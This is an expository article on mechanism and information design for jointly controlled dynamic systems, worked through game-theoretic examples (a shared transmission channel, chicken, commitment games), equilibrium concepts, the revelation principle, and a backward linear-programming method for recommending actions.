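# Mechanism design for a system designer who cannot control the agents' actions

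## What the designer controls and what it does not

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for arrangements under which self-interested people or firms will produce it. Most of game theory instead takes a situation as given and predicts how they will act in it. Economists have used mechanism design to choose auction formats, regulate industries and compare voting procedures. In one especially difficult version of the problem, the party that wants the result, called the designer, has a reward that depends on a system that changes over time, but only other parties, called the agents, act on that system.

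Two transmitters share a channel. At every step, each has some data packets waiting in a buffer and decides how many to send. If the total is within the channel's capacity, all the packets sent arrive. Otherwise none arrive, and they stay in the buffers while new packets keep coming in at random. Each sender wants its own packets to get through. The channel's operator wants high use of the channel and roughly equal treatment of the senders, but it cannot control how many packets either one sends. Similarly, a traffic authority cares about congestion across the whole network, but each driver picks a route.

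### The model

Sun and Nayyar (2026), in *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, use the shared channel to illustrate a general model. Time runs in steps $t = 1, \dots, T$, and $T$ is the horizon. The state $x_t$ describes the system at step $t$; for the channel it is the pair of buffer counts. Agents 1 and 2 choose actions $u^1_t$ and $u^2_t$, here the numbers of packets they send. The state then moves according to a transition function,

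$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u^1_t, u^2_t, n_t),$$

where $n_t$ stands for chance, here the new arrivals. A system of this kind, whose next state depends on the current state, the actions of several agents, and chance, is a jointly controlled system. Two agents keep the notation light, and the approach extends to more.

At each step agent $i$ earns a reward $r^i_t(x_t, u^1_t, u^2_t)$ and the designer earns $r^0_t(x_t, u^1_t, u^2_t)$. Everyone cares about an expected total:

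$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t(x_t, u^1_t, u^2_t)\right], \qquad i = 0, 1, 2.$$

The designer in this model has a reward $r^0$ but no action $u^0$, so its reward depends entirely on actions that other parties choose. *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (Sun and Nayyar, 2025) uses a wider model in which the designer also has an action. This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the agents' actions still affect both the state transition and the designer's reward.

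An agent's strategy $g^i$ is a complete plan: for every step, and for everything the agent might know by then, it specifies an action. A best response is a strategy that earns the agent as much as any other could, holding fixed what the other agent does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that for each agent $i$, with $j$ the other agent,

$$J^i(g^i, g^j) \ge J^i(\hat g^i, g^j) \quad \text{for every alternative strategy } \hat g^i.$$

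In an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone. This condition does not depend on the designer's objective $J^0$, so an equilibrium can be poor for the designer.

### An equilibrium the designer does not want

A small example is Sun and Nayyar's channel reduced to a single step. The channel carries three packets; sender 1 holds two and sender 2 holds one, so they cannot overload it. Each sender earns 1 for every packet it gets through. The designer's reward is the fraction of the channel in use plus a fairness score multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. The score is 1 when both send the same number, 0.9 when they send two and one, and 0.5 when only one of them sends. With $\alpha = 4$, and leaving out the case where sender 1 sends nothing (which it would never choose), the rewards are as follows.

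| | Sender 2 sends 0 | Sender 2 sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 sends 1 | agents 1 and 0; designer 2.33 | agents 1 and 1; designer 4.67 |
| Sender 1 sends 2 | agents 2 and 0; designer 2.67 | agents 2 and 1; designer 4.60 |

Sender 1 earns more by sending both its packets, and sender 2 by sending its one, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, but the designer would prefer the cell above it. The designer's loss is $0.1\alpha - 1/3$, which is slight at this weight and reaches 0.67 at $\alpha = 10$. Below $\alpha = 10/3$ there is no conflict, because the designer then wants the full channel more than equality. The equilibrium is bad only by the designer's measure, because the senders could not do better.

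### Four instruments

An instrument is anything the designer can set. There are four.

The designer can make recommendations. For example, the operator can privately tell each sender how many packets to send, though each sender is free to ignore the advice. An agent that takes its recommended action is called obedient. The designer can also use information, as when a government that knows whether conditions are good decides how much to tell a firm considering an investment. It can use payments, positive or negative. Road pricing in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, for instance, changes the cost of driving but lets drivers decide whether to drive. The designer can also set rules, such as a cap of one packet per sender per step.

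Of recommendations, information and payments, only payments help the designer in the small channel game. A recommendation cannot change what sender 1 does, because sending two packets is better for it than sending one, whatever it expects from sender 2. The designer can do no better than recommend what the senders would have done anyway. Giving the senders information does not help either, because both already know everything that bears on their choice. A payment can work, but sender 1 gives up 1 by holding a packet back, so the designer must pay it at least 1. If payments count one for one against the designer's reward, paying is worthwhile only when $0.1\alpha - 1/3$ exceeds 1, that is, when $\alpha$ is above about 13.3.

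The cap gives the designer its favourite cell without paying anything, but only if senders respect the cap. Hurwicz (2007) challenges that assumption in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*. In his account, a set of rules consists of the strategies open to each participant and an outcome function, which assigns an outcome to each combination of strategies. Legislation can change these directly, but it can change payoffs only through the outcomes. Hurwicz rejects the argument, sometimes made by economists, that a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing because nobody gains by departing from it alone. He objects that this comparison covers only the legal strategies, while the participants are really playing a larger game that includes illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal strategies are less attractive than the legal ones.

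For the channel, this means either equipment that physically cannot send a second packet or an expected penalty of more than 1. The first option resembles Hurwicz's example of parking lots with devices that slash the tyres of cars using the wrong exit. The second requires somebody to detect violations and impose the penalty, and whoever does this has interests too. If a rule seems to require no resources, the designer has usually left out those needed to enforce it.

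### The direct-control benchmark and commitment

A natural way to judge an instrument is to compare the reward it achieves with the direct-control benchmark, which is the reward the designer would get if it could choose every action itself. Computing this benchmark is an ordinary planning problem because the agents' incentives do not matter. One maximises $J^0$ over all ways of choosing the pair $(u^1_t, u^2_t)$, working backwards from step $T$. Sun and Nayyar call this case the "unconstrained designer". In the one-step game, the benchmark is 4.67 and the best recommendation yields 4.60.

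If the designer has the same information as the agents, no design can beat the benchmark in which the designer chooses the actions itself, because the designer could have chosen whatever actions the agents take under that design. If the agents know things that the designer does not, a designer that chooses the actions might do worse than one that leaves the choice to the agents. The benchmark therefore has to assume that the designer also knows what the agents know.

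A designer who cannot dictate the agents' actions can fall well short of the benchmark, and how far short depends on the instrument used. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates this for a game of chicken, in which two players each choose whether to yield and do worst if neither does. A designer who could dictate both moves would get a combined payoff of at most 12. The best equilibrium without randomisation gives 9, and the one in which both players randomise gives 9.33. A mediator that draws a pair of moves at random and tells each player only its own move can reach 10.5 (a correlated equilibrium). Gaining the remaining 1.5 requires changing the game itself, through payments or rules.

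All four instruments depend on commitment, the designer's ability to bind itself to a rule before the agents act. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) uses a typical order of moves. The designer first commits to a rule for sending messages. Chance then determines the state, and the agents receive their messages, act, and collect their payoffs. If the designer instead chose its message after seeing the state, the game would be different, because the agents would have to consider what the designer stood to gain from that message.

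Garrido-Merchán also illustrates the value of commitment with an example. A leader chooses top or bottom, and a follower chooses left or right. If the follower chooses left, the leader earns 2 from top and 1 from bottom. If the follower chooses right, the leader earns 4 from top and 3 from bottom. The follower earns 1 for matching top with left or bottom with right, and 0 otherwise. If they move simultaneously, the leader chooses top, which is better for it in either case. The follower foresees this and chooses left, so the leader earns 2.

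Now suppose the leader commits publicly to playing top with probability $p$. The follower's expected payoff is $p$ from left and $1-p$ from right, so it goes right as long as $p$ is below one half, and the leader's expected payoff is $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$. Raising $p$ to one half, where the follower is indifferent and by convention goes right, gives the leader 3.5. The gain of 1.5 comes entirely from a promise the leader would like to break, since once the follower has gone right, top is worth 4 and the promised mixture only 3.5. The follower must therefore be able to see the commitment and believe it. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Static Information Design*, call this assumption "iffy" in many applications of both mechanism design and information design.

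### Three kinds of design

Researchers divide the subject by what the designer can change. In classical mechanism design, the designer decides what the participants may do or say and what outcome follows. In information design, the game is fixed and the designer decides what the participants know when they play it. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) studies an intermediate case, equilibrium design, in which the designer inherits a game's states, actions and transitions and can only add incentives. The designer does this with a small automaton that tracks the history of play and rewards each agent accordingly. A budget limits the rewards at each step, and they are deducted from the designer's own reward.

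The names are less settled than this suggests. In *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design*, Zhang and Zhu (2021) count even changing the reward functions of an existing dynamic game as mechanism design. Bergemann and Morris treat information design as the special case of mechanism design in which the designer has no control over outcomes. Najib and Perelli add that mechanism designers care mainly about the agents' payoffs, while equilibrium designers care mainly about their own. This contrast is hard to accept, because profit is among the goals in the Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory*, and much of the classical work on auctions is about which format earns the seller most. The distinction based on the designer's authority does hold up.

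The classical theory is mostly the work of three economists, who shared the 2007 prize in economic sciences. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) dates its beginnings to 1960, when Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added the idea of incentive compatibility. A design is incentive compatible if no agent gains by being the only one to deviate from what the designer wants. Roger Myerson, in papers between 1979 and 1986, gave the most general form of the revelation principle, which lets a designer search for the best mechanism among only those in which agents report honestly. His 1982 paper is the closest earlier work to the problem here. Bergemann and Morris point out that it combines the case where the designer chooses the mechanism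 with the case where the game is fixed and the designer can only communicate, so agents must be willing both to tell the truth and to obey.

A design may have several equilibria, and the agents may settle on one the designer did not intend. For example, double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit bids, have equilibria with hardly any trade. In 1977 Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to when a mechanism can make every equilibrium a good one. Najib and Perelli address the same concern in equilibrium design by posing two problems, whether added incentives can raise the designer's payoff in its best equilibrium and whether they can raise it in its worst. A designer that solves only the first problem relies on the agents to choose an equilibrium that favours it.

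### Questions to settle before choosing an instrument

The designer's options depend on who sees the state. If everybody does, as in the channel, the designer has nothing to reveal and its recommendations can only coordinate the agents. If the designer knows more than the agents, it can influence them by choosing what to disclose. If the agents know more, much depends on whether the designer can learn what they know. Bergemann and Morris distinguish a designer that already knows the agents' private information, one that can ask for it but must give them a reason to answer honestly, and one that cannot ask.

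Whether the designer can see the agents' actions matters most for payments. An operator can pay a sender for holding back a packet only if it can count the packets sent. If it observes only whether the transmission got through, it has to pay for that result, which also depends on the other sender.

The designer also may not know the agents' rewards. In the channel game, the designer could calculate the minimum payment of 1 because it knew that a packet was worth 1 to its sender. Hurwicz instead assumes that each participant at first knows only its own preferences, technology and resources.

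The designer also needs to know how far ahead the agents look. A myopic agent weighs only its immediate reward, so by leaving a packet in the buffer it gives up at most the packet's value today. A farsighted agent weighs its whole future reward, including the chance to send the packet later and the risk of a penalty for a full buffer tomorrow. Every later recommendation or payment therefore affects its incentives today, which makes the calculation considerably more complicated. Sun and Nayyar's step-by-step method finds the best messaging design when agents are myopic, but when they are farsighted it guarantees only a design they will follow, which may not be the best one for the designer.

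Last, a designer that cannot commit in advance is just another player, and the agents will act on what they expect it to want when the time comes. In Garrido-Merchán's example, this lowers the leader's payoff from 3.5 to 2.

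## Choosing an assumption about how agents respond

A designer that cannot choose the agents' actions has to predict them, and the accuracy of its calculations depends on that prediction. Game theorists call a rule for predicting play a solution concept. Nash equilibrium is the best known. Most of the others use a similar test, which a plan passes if no agent can gain by departing from it while everybody else follows it. The concepts differ mainly in how much the agent knows when it decides whether to depart. An agent that knows more has more ways to gain by departing, so fewer plans pass.

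The safest prediction is that an agent will play a dominant strategy, which does at least as well for the agent as any alternative, whatever the others do. Most games don't have one, but both senders had one in the one-step channel game, so the operator did not need to know what either sender expected of the other.

### Chicken with and without a mediator

In the game of chicken described earlier, the agents earn the following.

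| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 6 and 6 | 2 and 7 |
| Agent 1 goes | 7 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Suppose the designer wants the largest total, which is 12 and requires both agents to yield. Neither agent has a dominant strategy, because each does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. In each of the two Nash equilibria without randomisation, one agent yields and the other goes, for a total of 9. In a third equilibrium, each agent yields with probability 2/3. Yielding then earns $6 \cdot \tfrac23 + 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac{14}{3}$ on average and going earns $7 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{14}{3}$, so neither agent can gain by changing its strategy. The expected total is 9.33, even though both agents go one time in nine.

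A designer acting as mediator can do better. It announces odds for the four cells, draws one cell, and privately tells each agent its own part. Let $a$ be the weight on the cell where both yield, $b$ the weight on each unequal cell, and $c$ the weight on the cell where both go. An agent that hears "yield" does not know whether the other agent heard "yield" or "go". It obeys if

$$6a + 2b \ge 7a + 0b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a \le 2b.$$

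An agent that hears "go" obeys if $7b + 0c \ge 6b + 2c$, that is, if $b \ge 2c$. The designer's total is $12a + 18b$. Weight on the cell where both go earns nothing, so the designer sets $c = 0$, which leaves $a + 2b = 1$. It then makes $a$ as large as the first inequality allows, which gives $a = \tfrac12$, $b = \tfrac14$ and a total of 10.5.

The unequal cells lower the total, but without them neither agent would obey. An agent that was sure the other would yield would go, earning 7 instead of 6. The recommendations must be private for the same reason. If both agents heard both recommendations, they would know which cell the designer had drawn. A public announcement could therefore only move them between Nash equilibria, and the total could never exceed 9.33.

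This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In general, the designer draws a combination of actions $a = (a_i, a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. The agent may consider any rule $\phi_i$ that replaces each recommended action with another, and no such rule may raise its expected payoff $u_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(\phi_i(a_i), a_{-i})\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\right].$$

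A coarse correlated equilibrium has to withstand fewer deviations than a correlated equilibrium, because each agent must choose between obeying and playing one fixed action before it hears its recommendation. Garrido-Merchán shows that the two concepts coincide when two agents have two actions each, as in chicken, but they differ in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the mediator tells both players to make the same move, choosing each move with probability 1/3. A player that commits in advance to any one move earns zero on average, the same as from obeying, so the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player that hears "rock" knows the other will play rock and gains by switching to paper.

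Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The designer's best total therefore cannot fall as the concept gets weaker, but a higher total is worth little if the agents can deviate in ways the concept leaves out. Coarse correlated equilibrium suits a mediator to which the agents hand over control. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) describes an extreme version, in which the mediator plays the whole game for every agent that has not opted out at the start. If the agents hear the advice and then choose for themselves, the designer needs the stricter correlated equilibrium. The coarse concept also applies to agents that learn by trial and error, because low regret (how much more an agent would have earned from its best single strategy) guarantees no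 more than a coarse correlated equilibrium.

If the designer also knows something the agents do not, its recommendations can depend on it. Let $\theta$ be the state, $\mu(\theta)$ its probability, and $q(a \mid \theta)$ the probability that the designer recommends $a$ in that state. The plan is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

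$$\sum_{\theta,\, a_{-i}} \mu(\theta)\, q(a_i, a_{-i} \mid \theta)\left[u_i(\theta, a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(\theta, b_i, a_{-i})\right] \ge 0.$$

Chicken is the case with a single state. With several states, a recommendation also gives the agent evidence about which state has occurred. Bergemann and Morris proved that these equilibria cover everything the agents might do in a one-shot game under any extra information they might receive. The designer can therefore look for the best recommendations instead of searching through every way of disclosing what it knows. If agents have private information that the designer can see, the inequality must hold for each piece of private information an agent might have.

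### Plans that hold up at every step

In a system that changes over time, a plan also specifies what agents do after someone departs from it. Suppose the channel operator asks sender 1 to hold back a packet today, and asks sender 2 to flood the channel tomorrow, in the final step, if sender 1 refuses. Flooding would block sender 2's own packets too. If sender 1 complies, the flooding never happens and sender 2 loses nothing by planning it, so the plan can be a Nash equilibrium. But once sender 1 had refused, sender 2 would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Sender 1 can work this out, so the threat doesn't affect sender 1's choice.

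A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such plans because it requires each agent's strategy to be a best response from every point the game can reach, including points that the plan avoids. *Information design in multi-stage games* (Makris and Renou, 2018) illustrates the difference with a two-stage game in which agent 1 chooses top or bottom, and then agent 2 chooses left or right.

| | Agent 2 chooses left | Agent 2 chooses right |
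|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses top | 2 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses bottom | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's move before choosing. In one Nash equilibrium, agent 2 plans to go right whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 chooses bottom and both earn 1. This equilibrium relies on an empty threat, because if agent 1 chose top, agent 2 would earn 2 from left and only 1 from right. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, agent 2 answers top with left and bottom with right, so agent 1 chooses top and both earn 2.

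Sun and Nayyar apply the same standard to recommendations. Let $c_t$ be the full record at step $t$: the current state and all earlier states, actions and recommendations. Obedience is sequentially rational if, for each agent $i$, every step $t$, every possible record $c_t$ and every alternative strategy $g^i$,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\text{obey}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r^i_k \,\Big|\, c_t\right] \ge \mathbb{E}^{g^i}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r^i_k \,\Big|\, c_t\right],$$

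where the other agent obeys on both sides. Ordinary Nash equilibrium makes this comparison only once, at the start. Here it must also hold after records in which somebody has already disobeyed. For agents with private information, Sun and Nayyar make the comparison at each value of what the designer and both agents know in common, and for myopic agents they replace the sum with the immediate reward.

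A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every agent uses a Markov rule, meaning that its behaviour depends only on the current state. An agent may still deviate from its rule in any way. A single decision maker can do just as well under this restriction, but Garrido-Merchán notes that with several agents it removes equilibria in which they reward or punish each other for past behaviour.

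The designer may also need to react to what the agents have done. In a variant of the two-stage game, agent 2 does not see the first move and the designer wants to maximise agent 1's payoff. Without the designer's help, agent 1 chooses bottom, because it is better against both left and right. Agent 2 then goes right, and each earns 1. Telling agent 2 the first move raises agent 1's payoff to 2. Makris and Renou (2021), in the later *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, find a design that raises it further. The designer tells agent 1 to choose top or bottom with equal probability, and then tells agent 2 to go left only if agent 1 obeyed.

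When agent 2 hears "left", it thinks top and bottom equally likely. Left and right then both earn it 1 on average, so it is willing to obey. Agent 1 obeys "bottom", which earns it 3. It also obeys "top", which earns it 2, because if it switched to bottom, agent 2 would go right and agent 1 would get only 1. Agent 1 averages 2.5, and no disclosure scheme can give it more, because agent 2 can always secure 1 by going right. If the designer issued all its recommendations at the outset, each agent would get only 1. To get agent 1 an average of 2.5, the designer must see agent 1's move and tell agent 2 only part of what it saw.

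Two further equilibrium concepts apply when a mediator advises agents in games with stages. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator gives an agent each recommendation only when the agent reaches the decision it applies to. An agent that received its whole plan at the start could use the extra information to find a profitable way to deviate. In a communication equilibrium, agents also send the mediator reports, which may be false. The mediator remembers these reports and can use one agent's report when advising another.

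Memory can help a mediator raise the players' payoffs. Zhang and Sandholm construct a game in which even coarse correlation gives each of two players exactly 1/2, while a better-informed mediator that remembers what it has learned can give each of them 3/4. The mediator tells one player how a coin landed when that helps both, and withholds information about a move that would tempt a player to deviate. Memory also makes the best design easier to compute. For communication equilibria, Zhang and Sandholm give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree. For extensive-form correlated equilibria, the problem is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect a fast method that works for every game. However, the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. When everybody sees the state, a designer can avoid the tree by solving a small linear program for each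 state, working backwards from the end.

The table sets out what each concept assumes about the agent and the designer.

| Concept | What the agent knows when it deviates | What the designer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | Possibly everything the others will do | Find or create a game in which one strategy is always best |
| Nash | The others' strategies, but not how their random choices turn out | Get the agents to expect the same equilibrium |
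| Coarse correlated | Only the odds of each recommendation | Draw joint actions and hold agents to them once they opt in |
| Correlated | Its own recommendation | Draw joint actions and tell each agent only its part |
| Bayes correlated | Its own recommendation and private information | See the state and the agents' information, and recommend accordingly |
| Subgame perfect | What has happened so far | Rely only on threats and promises the agents would carry out |
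| Markov perfect | What has happened so far | Do without rewards and punishments for past behaviour |
| Extensive-form correlated | Its recommendations up to now | Release each recommendation when the agent needs it |
| Communication | Its recommendations up to now, including any it got by lying | Collect reports, remember them and use them in advising others |

### When reports and recommendations are enough

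A mediator could communicate with agents in any language, including codes, hints or several rounds of questions. The revelation principle lets the designer consider only direct schemes, in which agents honestly report what they know, the mediator recommends actions, and the agents follow the recommendations. The principle holds for a solution concept if direct schemes can reproduce every outcome of every communication scheme. Myerson's 1982 paper established it for one-shot games. In 1986, Myerson and Françoise Forges studied games with several stages in separate papers.

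*The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) describes how Forges showed that the revelation principle carries over to multistage games if the solution concept is Nash equilibrium. In the proof, each agent has an imaginary personal mediator, which takes the agent's report, handles the complicated communication and returns an action. An agent that controls its personal mediator has no reason to lie to it. Honesty and obedience are still optimal when all the personal mediators are merged with the central one, because each agent has lost some ways to deviate and gained none.

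Nash equilibrium permits empty threats, so Myerson defined a stricter concept, sequential communication equilibrium. He showed that its outcomes are those of honest and obedient Nash equilibria in which nobody ever takes a codominated action. An action is codominated if an agent who assumes that others will avoid codominated actions later could have no good reason to take it, whatever the agent believed about what it cannot see.

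According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, researchers have often cited Myerson and then considered only direct schemes, without quite claiming that this loses no generality. It can lose generality under sequential equilibrium, a standard concept that also restricts what agents may believe after a surprise. Their counterexample has two agents. Agent 1 picks A, B or C and then privately sees a signal, n or p, each equally likely. The mediator picks A or B. Agent 1 gains 1 if its pick differs from the mediator's, loses 1 if agent 2 punishes it, and loses 3 if it picks C. Agent 2 sees only whether the picks differ, and loses 1 by punishing unless agent 1 picked C and saw p. The designer wants the picks to match and agent 2 not to punish.

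To deter a mismatch, agent 2 must be ready to punish one, so it must believe that a mismatch means agent 1 picked C and saw signal p. Agent 2 cannot hold this belief in a direct scheme. The mediator can never recommend C, since agent 1 would not obey. If agent 1 picked C by mistake, it would send whichever report made punishment least likely, whatever its signal. A recommendation to punish therefore cannot make p more likely than n, and agent 2 will ignore it.

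The designer can fix this by adding one message, a "free pass" in which the mediator promises agent 1 to disregard its report. An agent with a free pass has no reason to lie. When agent 2 is told to punish, it can now suppose that agent 1 received a free pass, played C by mistake and honestly reported p, and that the mediator then broke its promise by mistake. The mediator sends the free pass with a probability that shrinks to zero, so agents never receive one in equilibrium, but the possibility of one makes the threat credible.

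Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the revelation principle still holds for sequential equilibrium in games with a single agent, games with only hidden information, games with only hidden actions, and some models of social learning. To calculate what is achievable in all other multistage games, the designer can delete the codominated actions and find the honest and obedient Nash equilibria of what remains. The designer may need an extra message, but only to implement the design. Makris and Renou use a similar method to extend Bayes correlated equilibrium to multistage games. They imagine an additional player that knows everything and reports it to the mediator, and then apply the revelation principle for whichever solution concept they are using.

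### Good equilibria beside bad ones

In the 10.5 design for chicken, an agent told to yield expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, so its expected payoff is 14/3 whether it obeys or not. The calculation assumes that the agent breaks this tie in the designer's favour, as does Zhang and Sandholm's method. This assumption is partly a technical convenience. Without it, there would be no best design, because designs could get ever closer to a total of 10.5 without reaching it. Here the designer can remove the tie by moving one percentage point of probability from the cell where both yield to the cells where only one does. Obeying is then strictly better for the agent, and the total falls only to 10.47.

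This remedy isn't always available. An agent that randomises in a Nash equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it mixes, so only plans without randomisation can be strict Nash equilibria, as *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Private recommendations help because the designer does the randomising, and each agent can strictly prefer the action recommended to it. Even then, strictness determines an agent's behaviour only if the agent expects the others to comply.

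That expectation may be wrong. In chicken, both agents can ignore the mediator and settle on the equilibrium in which agent 1 yields and agent 2 goes. Neither would want to change its move alone, whatever odds the designer had chosen for the recommendations. Whitmeyer (2026) observes in *What it is to Obey* that when the agents already know everything relevant to their payoffs, every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium whatever the mediator says. So although recommendations can raise the best equilibrium total in chicken from 9.33 to 10.5, they cannot raise the worst above 9.

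Economists distinguish partial implementation, in which the outcome the designer wants is one equilibrium among possibly several, from full implementation, in which every equilibrium gives an outcome the designer wants. The obedience inequalities guarantee only partial implementation. Agents may still coordinate on obeying if the recommendation itself makes obedience the obvious thing to expect from others, but the inequalities do not guarantee that they will.

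If the designer knows more than the agents, it can sometimes eliminate bad equilibria by telling them more than which action to take. In Whitmeyer's example, each of two agents has a target action, and one agent is the leader and the other the follower. The leader prefers its target whatever the follower does. The follower prefers its target if the leader chooses its own target, and the other action if not. If the designer tells each agent its target but not its role, each thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, so on average it prefers to choose its target only if the other agent does. In one equilibrium both choose their targets, and in another neither does. If the designer also reveals the roles, the bad equilibrium disappears, because the leader chooses its target and the follower then does the same.

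Whitmeyer proves that, when agents are uncertain about the state, a designer can safely limit its search to messages that just recommend an action in every game only if it assumes the agents will play its favourite equilibrium. A more cautious designer has to consider richer messages, which undermines the main convenience of the revelation principle.

In *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, Farhadi and Chli (2026) study agents who decide whether to take a costly action, such as getting vaccinated, that is worth more to each the more others take it. They design for the worst case by assuming that agents will settle on the equilibrium in which the fewest act. To state their condition, sequential obedience, they imagine the designer inviting agents in some order. Each agent must be willing to accept, on average, even if it expects only those invited before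 it to accept.

Suppose an agent loses 1 by acting alone, and two agents gain 0.5 each by acting together. Ordinary obedience holds, because an agent that expects the other to act gains 0.5 by joining. Under sequential obedience, an agent that is equally likely to come first or second expects $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(0.5) = -0.25$ and refuses. If each agent gained 2 by acting together, the average would be 0.5 and the agent would accept. The method also needs some state of the world in which an agent gains even by acting alone. The agents' doubt about whether they are in that state starts the chain of acceptances. In simulations of vaccination and technology adoption, Farhadi and Chli find that designs based on ordinary obedience overestimate the welfare that cautious agents would produce.

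Money can also remove bad equilibria. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) adds side payments to mechanisms in which agents report private information. Each agent's payments average zero as long as the others are honest, so they don't change the incentive to tell the truth, but large enough payments eliminate every equilibrium in which agents lie. The designer can come as close as it likes to the payoff it wanted, with honesty as the only equilibrium. The proof assumes that each agent's information concerns only its own preferences and is independent of what the others know, that money enters everyone's payoff additively, and that payments can be arbitrarily large.

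## Recommending actions when everyone sees the same state

In the shared channel, the operator and both senders see how full the buffers are, and they all remember every earlier state, action and recommendation. The operator therefore knows only one thing that a sender doesn't, which is what it has just recommended to the other sender. In Sun and Nayyar's model, the designer can influence the agents only through this advantage. At each step, the designer draws a pair of recommended actions using probabilities it fixed in advance, like the mediator in the game of chicken.

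### The obedience inequality

Let $g_t(m^1, m^2 \mid x_t)$ be the probability that the designer recommends $m^1$ to agent 1 and $m^2$ to agent 2 in state $x_t$. This is a Markov rule. An agent 1 that hears $m^1$ does not know $m^2$, but it knows the odds, so it gives each possible $m^2$ the probability

$$\frac{g_t(m^1, m^2 \mid x_t)}{\sum_{m} g_t(m^1, m \mid x_t)}.$$

Suppose agent 1 now takes some action $u$ while agent 2 obeys. Agent 1 earns its immediate reward, and the system moves to a new state. Let $W^1_{t+1}(x)$ be agent 1's continuation value in state $x$ if everybody obeys from then on. The action is worth

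$$R^1_t(u, m^2) = r^1_t(x_t, u, m^2) + \mathbb{E}\left[W^1_{t+1}\big(f_t(x_t, u, m^2, n_t)\big)\right],$$

where the average is over chance, $n_t$. Agent 1 obeys if $R^1_t(m^1, m^2)$, averaged over what agent 2 may have heard, is at least as large as the same average for any other action. The denominator in the probabilities is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_{m^2} g_t(m^1, m^2 \mid x_t)\left[R^1_t(m^1, m^2) - R^1_t(u, m^2)\right] \ge 0$$

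for every recommendation $m^1$ and every alternative $u$. Agent 2 has a matching set of inequalities. If the designer never recommends $m^1$ in this state, the inequality reads $0 \ge 0$ and imposes nothing.

This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium in a one-step game with payoffs $R$. These payoffs include future rewards, so whether an agent accepts a recommendation depends on how good the next state is for it as well as on its immediate reward.

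The inequality considers only a single act of disobedience, but this is enough to rule out gains from plans with several. In any such plan, the agent obeys after the last departure, so the inequality guarantees that obeying at that point would have been at least as good for the agent. The agent can therefore drop that departure without loss, and the same argument then applies to each earlier one in turn. In their earlier paper on messaging, Sun and Nayyar point out that the number of alternative strategies is exponentially large, while the number of inequalities grows only in proportion to the number of situations and messages.

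The inequalities also cover histories in which an agent has already disobeyed. When the designer's rule is Markov and the other agent obeys, the past can affect an agent's future only through the current state. So if obeying is worthwhile in a state, it is worthwhile however the system reached that state, as sequential rationality requires.

### A linear program for each state

Once the continuation values are known, every $R$ is a fixed number, so the obedience inequalities and the designer's expected reward are linear in the unknown probabilities. Maximising the reward subject to these inequalities is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

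The continuation values depend on what the designer will recommend later, however. If it tried to choose the recommendations for all steps at once, the inequalities would contain products of today's probabilities and tomorrow's values, and the problem would no longer be linear. Sun and Nayyar avoid this by working backwards. After the final step $T$ there is no future, so all continuation values are zero. For each state $x_T$, the designer solves

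$$\max_{g}\ \sum_{m^1, m^2} g_t(m^1, m^2 \mid x_t)\left[r^0_t(x_t, m^1, m^2) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\right]\right]$$

with $t = T$, subject to the obedience inequalities and to the probabilities being nonnegative and adding up to one. Here $V_{t+1}$ is the designer's own continuation value. The solution gives the odds for that state, and with them the values $V_T(x_T)$, $W^1_T(x_T)$ and $W^2_T(x_T)$. The designer treats these as constants when it solves the programs for step $T-1$, and continues in this way to step 1.

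If a channel has two buffers that each hold up to three packets, there are 16 states, so ten steps require 160 programs, one for each state at each step. The largest program, for the state with both buffers full, has 16 probabilities and 24 obedience inequalities. Solving a separate program for each history would be infeasible, because when both buffers are full, a single step can extend a history with any of 256 combinations of recommendations and actions.

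Each of these programs has a solution. The one-step game with payoffs $R$ always has a Nash equilibrium, possibly a randomised one, and the designer can reproduce it by drawing each agent's action independently with the equilibrium probabilities. In Sun and Nayyar's earlier model, a solution is not guaranteed, because the model fixes in advance which messages the designer may send and how the agents should respond.

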